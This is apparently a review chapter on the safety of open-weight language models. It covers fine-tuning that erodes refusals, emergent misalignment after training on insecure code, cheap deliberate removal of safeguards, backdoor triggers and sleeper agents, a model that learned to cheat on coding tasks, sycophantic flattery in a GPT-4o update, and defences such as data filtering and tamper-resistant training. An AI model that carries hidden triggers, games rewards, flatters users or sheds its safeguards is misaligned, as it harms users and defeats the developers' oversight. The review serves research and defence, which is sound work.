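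*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, pairing 14 medical models with their general-purpose parents. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Medical training brought no significant safety benefit overall, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a model trained on medicine will follow medical ethics. Many of the parents already had weak safeguards in this setting, as the median open-weight model in the study broke the ethical rules on 72.8% of the orders.

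In a smaller case from finance, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But on prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, the share of answers that used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. All the percentages from this test are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that it had only 24 prompts and the rise came from seven of them. The result is still a useful warning that a general safety test can miss the harm that matters most in a particular job.

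### How much of the measured loss is real?

Some of the measured effect of retraining on safeguards is an artefact of the tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up. Most studies also choose their training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a company would pick those that make the model perform best at its task.

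Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian institute, therefore trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and tracked both accuracy and safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. By the end, when accuracy was usually highest, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as before training. Only the smallest model was less safe on average, and one was safer.

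They also found a basic error in the automatic judge's scoring. Models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a one-letter reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is useless.

Human readers give the best check on the size of the effect. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests before training and 17.9% after, but detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean at all. Three native speakers outside the team, who did not know which version had written each answer, confirmed the rise but put it at about 40% to 75% of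 the classifier's figure. (One of the researchers had also read answers blind and detected no significant rise.)

A model can lose safeguards by accident when it is retrained, though published figures may overstate the loss. The practical argument for a duty to retest is that nobody can yet predict this loss well from the base model and the retraining data. A developer therefore has to test the finished derivative in every language it will serve, with people reading some of the answers.

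### Why harmless training weakens refusals

The most widely cited explanation is that safety training changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models with and without safety training as each predicted a harmful answer one word fragment at a time. At position *k* in the answer, they measured the difference between the two sets of predictions as

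D_k = Σ p_safe(w) × log( p_safe(w) / p_orig(w) )

where *p_safe(w)* is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the fragment *w*, *p_orig(w)* is the probability from the model without safety training, and the sum runs over all possible fragments. *D_k* is zero when the two models predict the same thing. It was high for the first few fragments and much lower after that.

In a second experiment, a Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help, so safety training could get most of its effect by making such openings likely.

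Training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse at the start of a response. People who write example answers put the refusal first, and they rarely write one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces later text that could lower its reward.

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain few refusals, so training on them can make a model less likely to open with a refusal. Once the model starts to answer instead, its safety training has little influence on the rest of the response. This explanation is partly inference, because the 2024 paper measured word-by-word changes during training on harmful examples rather than ordinary data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes this shallowness as a known property of current models but cites the 2024 paper for it.

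The direction of the change to the weights also matters. Nikkumbh and colleagues changed their model's weights at random by as much as fine-tuning had. This moved the share of flagged Korean answers by only 0.3 points either way, whereas fine-tuning raised it by 14.1 points. Disturbing the weights in general therefore doesn't explain the loss of safeguards.

Developers can recover some of the refusals lost in retraining. Seth and colleagues partly repaired their medical model in about four seconds by blending in weights from safer versions of it, layer by layer. Its refusal rate rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, about halfway back to the original, with no loss on medical questions. A cruder patch at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical knowledge. Nikkumbh and colleagues had some success with a simpler remedy. They added to the training data five copies each of 47 of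 the base model's own refusals, but the retrained model also refused more harmless requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions chosen in advance. An open-weight Qwen model trained on the same data reached about 5% on the eight questions.

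In the controls, models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the misaligned models seem to have generalized from the implied intention to harm the user.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. The researchers compared their model, which was trained on insecure code, with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied far more often but rarely produced hostile statements that users hadn't requested, whereas the first still refused most harmful requests. A developer who tested only for refusals could miss the problem. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, so ordinary tests would not have found the misbehavior.

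Later experiments came closer to what downstream developers do. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, including from very small models. Because these datasets were deliberately bad, the experiments don't show how many accidental mistakes in, for example, a clinic's records would be enough to cause misalignment.

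Part of the cause appears to be that the model takes on a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that was most active on text by or about morally dubious people. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, retraining mainly makes the model more likely to play a kind of person it learned from its original training text, rather than teaching it new vices.

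Wang and colleagues also restored normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples. Repair may be harder in models that process images. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that later training on harmless data only partly reversed the damage. On one picture, the misalignment score fell from 95 to 55, but the model's description was still judgmental and stereotyped.

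Developers can use the mechanism behind the security-class control to prevent wider misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

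### Deliberate removal

With enough effort, people have removed the safeguards from every released model tested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences against tampering can only make removal harder. Removal has sometimes cost very little. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents.

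The largest open-weight models cost far more to retrain than smaller ones, and Tse and colleagues expect this to concentrate the risk among well-resourced groups. But if one group publishes its retrained model, others need only the means to run it.

Removing refusals mainly exposes what a model could already do. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a few harmful examples also complied with kinds of request that the examples did not cover. They took this as a sign that the training had uncovered existing behaviour. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks is a separate and usually harder task, which some developers attempt themselves before a release.

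### Flaws that derivatives inherit

According to Tse and colleagues, a derivative model may inherit its base model's weaknesses to hostile prompts or its ability to game monitoring, as well as its biases. The derivative's developer may not know to look for these problems.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is the hardest case. Qi and colleagues trained one into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, which looks reasonably safe, but to 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that such behaviour can survive later safety training, so a downstream developer could carefully retrain an affected base model and still pass the backdoor on.

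Casper and colleagues point out that when many parties modify and redistribute a model, any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour. Safety losses can also build up along a chain of derivatives, because someone who starts from a derivative gets only the refusals that remain in it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models. Its sample included models trained for ordinary tasks, models trained on harmful data and models whose makers had removed the refusals. The paper selected these models partly for good documentation, so the sample can't show how common each kind is.

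Traits can even pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them, a finding that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) mentions alongside emergent misalignment. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed a stronger preference for owls. Misalignment could spread the same way. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models, so it is a greater concern when most new derivatives come from one family, as they now do from Qwen.

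In all these experiments, the researchers planted the trait themselves. The results show that flaws can pass from one model to another and go undetected in ordinary tests, but we can't infer from them how many released base models contain a serious flaw.

### Records of real misuse

The best-documented harm is the creation of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported in 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Casper and colleagues, citing the charity and other researchers, write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

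Investigators can count these images because each image is itself the harm, regardless of how it was made. The count is a minimum because it covers only one forum for one month. The link to open-weight models is less certain than the count, because images rarely contain proof of which model made them.

Records about text models mostly show that modified versions are available. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone might download one to commit fraud, but also to write violent fiction, test a company's defences or avoid pointless refusals. The same paper cites research on variants trained for malicious tasks, which is better evidence of their makers' intent but doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

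In 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and extremism. He then deployed the resulting model, GPT-4chan, on that board without telling its users, and it publicly posted hateful text. Nobody measured how the posts affected the people who read them. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, which first restricted access and then disabled it.

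The events of 2026 add less evidence than their publicity might suggest, because the government tests of Kimi K3 had no real victim and the Chinese model involved in the Hugging Face break-in helped the defenders.

Much misuse of text models would leave no record that anyone could count. When a person writes phishing emails with a derivative on their own computer, no provider is in a position to notice. A victim may report the email, but nothing in it identifies the model, and Tse and colleagues note that users can strip out any labelling built into an open-weight model. The shortage of documented cases therefore doesn't show whether such misuse is rare or common.

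### The comparison with closed models

People misuse closed models too, sometimes on a large scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made sexualized images of real women and children on the social network X, and the company restricted the feature after an international outcry.

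In both cases the provider could act. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated it and banned the accounts. A provider can also withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful in itself. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, which had more than three million downloads a month.

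Providers of closed models investigate incidents and publish what they find, so counts of reported incidents make closed models look worse than they are relative to open-weight models. Testing both under the same conditions avoids this bias. In the hospital robot study, closed models broke the ethical rules on a median of 23.7% of harmful orders, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models. But Nakao and Takemoto also found that larger and newer open-weight models were safer, so part of the gap probably reflects the models' size and age rather than who holds the weights.

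Hosted fine-tuning narrows the difference between open and closed models. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2024 that a closed model that customers can retrain has much the same risks as an open one, and OpenAI's screening had not stopped the attacks in the 2023 experiments. Better screening would catch some malicious customers, but it can't prevent accidental loss of safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples contain nothing for a filter to detect.

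The argument is right about how easily retraining removes refusals, but a provider that holds the retrained weights can do more afterwards than the argument implies. It can test the model before the customer uses it, filter the model's answers and shut it down. These powers help only if the provider uses them, and they burden honest customers, who may have to let the provider inspect their training data and conversations.

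## Can a model resist harmful changes and stay open to useful ones?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Several methods make it harder to teach a model dangerous skills, but attackers have so far needed only a little more effort to do it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked best, and does little damage to the model's abilities in other subjects.

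Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, the realistic aim is what Casper and colleagues call making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A base model also has to remain easy to adapt for honest purposes. Two ratios describe the goal:

H = cost of harmful retraining with the defence / cost without it

U = cost of useful retraining with the defence / cost without it

A good defence makes H large and keeps U close to 1. Cost here includes data and expertise as well as computing. A large H can still offer little protection, because making a five-dollar attack twenty times as expensive raises its cost to only a hundred dollars.

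A content filter shipped alongside the model leaves both ratios at 1 because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, such safeguards "can be trivially disabled". The filter is still useful to honest developers who want a ready-made one.

### Removing the knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learned a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one trained to hide what it knows. It used fairly harmless questions about virology and laboratory techniques as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

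Their screening had two stages. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched all the training text for them. About 92% of documents passed because they contained too few of these terms. The rest were flagged, and a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then clear the harmless ones. The stronger filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase only, where it cut the share of documents deleted from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

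The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the dangerous-biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. (The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.)

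To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid the protections added after training. Filtering therefore also guards against the kind of accidental loss of protection that affects refusals.

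Later work filters training data more finely. An article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and deleting the whole article also removes the useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words, with medicine as the test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would after one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Removing only words slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences.

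### What an attacker can still do

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but the computing is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model at about $50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable training text, which may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, though these also covered other subjects. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

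The data for specialized biology models are often public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the largest model's performance in 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. Developers have already used similar filtering in real releases, including Evo 2, a genome model.

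An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer using a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, blocked this, but no defence the team tried worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

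How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to what a person could do alone. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the additional help to be limited. But a model might also do the searching. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for information in their own subject, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may search it badly too. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

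### Why filtering seemed to fail for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model without the same cut, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two were about equally strong on general tests, so gpt-oss should have been weaker at biology if the cut had worked, but it was no weaker.

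The most likely explanation is that halving the relevant data has a very different effect from removing it. After halving, a fact that appeared in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* deleted every flagged document from the main phase of training. In the later review, Casper and O'Brien, who led that study, and their co-authors argue that filtering may be sensitive to such details. They add that developers often don't report how much data a filter removed, which makes precise comparison difficult.

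The gpt-oss comparison is also loose. The two models probably differed in more than their biology data, and the comparison tests the halving, not the older filter, which o4-mini may also have had. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, because the extra text seemed to make little difference. That is not very reassuring if the reason is that gpt-oss already knows most of what the text contains.

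### Training a model to resist

Filtering has to happen before training, which is no help to a developer with a finished model. Tamper-resistant training tries to protect such a model by rehearsing the attack. A method called TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning again and again, and changes the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize

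error on useful tasks(θ) + λ × harmful ability(θ after the simulated attack)

where λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance. The obvious weakness is that a real attacker can train in a way the developer did not simulate.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. A common method, RMU, changes the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces random-looking internal numbers and other text produces the same numbers as before. The model then does very badly on the subject, but fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge, so RMU probably disrupts access to it without erasing much.

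Both approaches have performed poorly in outside tests. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including five that other teams had specially defended, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model too damaged to be useful poses little threat. All 21 models failed, each reaching at least 0.74 under some attack on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests.

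TAR lowered the worst score of its base model by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from not following the requested answer format. Another defence, Booster, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack but failed against the full-strength one. *TamperBench* tested whether models keep refusing, so its results do not apply to models that lack the knowledge in the first place.

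The newest approach combines filtering with unlearning during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first removed the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on some of the removed documents:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the error on retained text

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × gradient of the error on removed medical text

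η is the size of an ordinary step, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The first kind of step makes the model better at predicting ordinary text, and the second makes it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows results for models with about one billion weights. The middle columns show how far the model's probability for the correct answers fell below an unfiltered model's. Higher numbers mean more damage.

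| Method | Damage to medicine | Damage to biology | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing individual words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as filtering alone did, and it damaged the model's performance on biology only slightly more. But fine-tuning a model of this size on two million tokens still takes less than a minute on one H100, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. "Undoing" here means only that the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one to the end of the attack.

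The evidence is mixed on whether such defences get stronger in larger models, which matters because the leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as those tested. In *DETER*, the text needed to undo suppression grew fivefold between the smallest and largest models, while the amount needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more computing and more data in larger protein models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, but they had also trained their larger models on more text, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

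### Can dangerous abilities be separated out?

All of this assumes that a developer can remove a dangerous ability without removing much else. Thinking Machines Lab has made this a research aim. Contrary to a common assumption, it argues that dangerous abilities do not arise automatically as a model becomes more intelligent. Much of biology, in its view, consists of particular experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these from particular documents because it cannot easily work them out by reasoning. The company calls this a hypothesis and gives two reasons to doubt it. A capable model might re-derive what the filter removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

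The protein models support the hypothesis. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had not learned much about one family from the others. Studies of filtering also find that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, at least up to a few billion weights. If larger models could reconstruct the missing knowledge from the rest of their training data, the gap should have shrunk. But these studies mostly measured prediction and short answers. A much larger model that can reason for hours and run experiments might reconstruct what was removed.

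Hacking is harder to filter because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a program needs to read code, understand how memory works and test ideas, as any good programmer does. Defenders also use descriptions of flaws to fix them, so a filter that removed these descriptions would make the model worse at security work. A model can also learn hacking without documents, through reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether a program breaks. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

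In government tests, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best closed models at command-line work but was far behind them at writing exploits, which suggests that even these skills are partly separate. But this doesn't show that the model would resist being trained to hack. A model with strong programming skills may need little further training to catch up, and the tests did not measure how much.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module but changed the rest of the model only part of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in the module. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting the module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the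 training data. When only half the text was labelled, deleting the modules removed more knowledge than filtering did. The model without its modules predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

Even 60% leaves much of the knowledge in place. The cybersecurity result also concerns predicting the text of research papers, which is very different from breaking into a computer. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

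Filtering seems least suited to shaping a model's attitudes and manners. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. Filtering could therefore keep a model from knowing how to make a pathogen without stopping it from trying to help someone who asks.

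### The price for honest users

A model that resisted every kind of retraining would be useless as a base model. Filtering is much more selective. A company that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts loses little if the model never read about dangerous viruses, so U should stay close to 1 for most customers. Filtering disadvantages people who work in or near the removed subject. If a developer suppressed medicine as Glarou and Jaggi did, a hospital would need about 20 times as much medical text to catch up, just as an attacker would.

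The hospital and the attacker can both afford the computing, so its cost won't stop the attacker. A shortage of data might, because a hospital has its own records, while someone who wants to make a weapon may have no good source of training text. This is why Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous biological data as well as filtering it from models. Restricting data would do little to prevent hacking, because anyone can download code and practise on it.

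Maiwald and colleagues also came closest to measuring both sides of the trade-off. They tested how easily an attacker could undo the filter, and they also fine-tuned their largest models for an ordinary scientific task, predicting how mutations affect proteins. After training on a mixture of viral and non-viral examples, the filtered model still scored 0.063 lower than the unfiltered one on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A vaccine researcher would therefore get a somewhat worse model from the same data and effort. Training on non-viral examples alone closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap on viral proteins. Harmless retraining in a neighbouring subject can therefore restore part of what a filter removed, even though retraining on Wikipedia articles did not.

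Filtering can also make one useful change easier. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method can therefore affect how well others can shape the model later.

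Defences added after training have a worse record. The TAR model lost more than half its score on general knowledge, and a customer who starts from it would have to make up that loss before gaining anything. None of these studies measured how much a defence adds to the cost of a range of everyday fine-tuning jobs, so U is still mostly unknown.

Removable modules offer specialists another way to get the missing ability. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and let approved researchers use the complete version on the developer's own servers. Those researchers would not have to retrain anything, but they would again depend on the developer's permission, which open weights are supposed to avoid.

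## How should a developer decide whether to release the weights?

A developer can justify publishing a model's weights if the expected benefits outweigh the harm people could do with the model, including after they retrain it. Developers mostly ask only whether the release would add much to the risk from models people can already get. This test works for a single release, but each release in a long series can pass it while the total risk keeps growing. Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer with serious doubts has reason to offer the model as a monitored service first and decide later whether to release the weights.

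### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what exists without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their expected harm, which is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes. Of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined, six left out part of the analysis needed to show that open models had made things worse.

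The answer depends on what people would have without the release. Three comparisons are common:

- The internet. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia describes it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's.
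- Closed models. Someone might get the same help from a closed model by evading its safeguards. This argument is only as good as the safeguards are bad, so it needs evidence about how often they fail.
- Existing open-weight models. If people can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little. Thinking Machines Lab relied on this comparison for Inkling, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss alongside a comparison with a closed model.

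The answer can also differ between harms. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone. The judgement about software flaws is out of date now that models have become far better at hacking.

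Marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method for assessing marginal risk doesn't weigh risks against benefits, consider the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace and colleagues imagined a group with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate what such a group might do, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

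OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, OpenAI also trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist questions from public and internal collections. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used another model, o3, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

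They compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on four biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
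| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failed experiments, using procedures not available online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The researchers trained the model to hack using 264 contest challenges in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges excluded from the training rose only slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, so more training on hacking did little to fix them.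 The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. This conclusion is cautious in one respect, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not competing open-weight models, and so probably overestimated its lead over them. In other respects, they may have underestimated the risk. A real attacker might have more data or better software, or might continue the model's original training on biology documents. The version of o3 without refusals also overstates what an outsider could get from the closed model, which makes the release of gpt-oss look like a smaller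 change than it was.

The comparison with o3 also served to check the model against a fixed limit, regardless of what other developers had released. OpenAI's policy defines a "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, so a model weaker than o3 was below it too.

### Thinking Machines Lab's test of Inkling

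Staff at Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling and Inkling-Small for knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also tested how the models responded to direct requests for harmful content and to attempts to misuse them as agents with tools. A further test paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

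Four outside organizations had access before release:

| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that broke the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognizes that someone is testing it |

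The company says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Where the relevant question was the strength of safeguards, it says the testers did not find them meaningfully weaker.

Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond those models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the smaller model.

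This conclusion is plausible, because stronger open-weight models were already available in July 2026. But Thinking Machines Lab published less evidence than OpenAI. It gives no scores for the dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders can't see how close the models came to their rivals. Its published safety scores mostly measure refusals. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety test, it lists 78.0% for Inkling, 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. The refusals behind a good score protect ordinary users, but they don't protect against someone who retrains the model.

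The retraining test was also milder than OpenAI's. As the company describes it, the variants learned to comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its model better at biology and hacking. Testing for added capabilities matters especially for Inkling, because its developer recommends it as easy to customize. Even so, few developers do as much testing as Inkling's. In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

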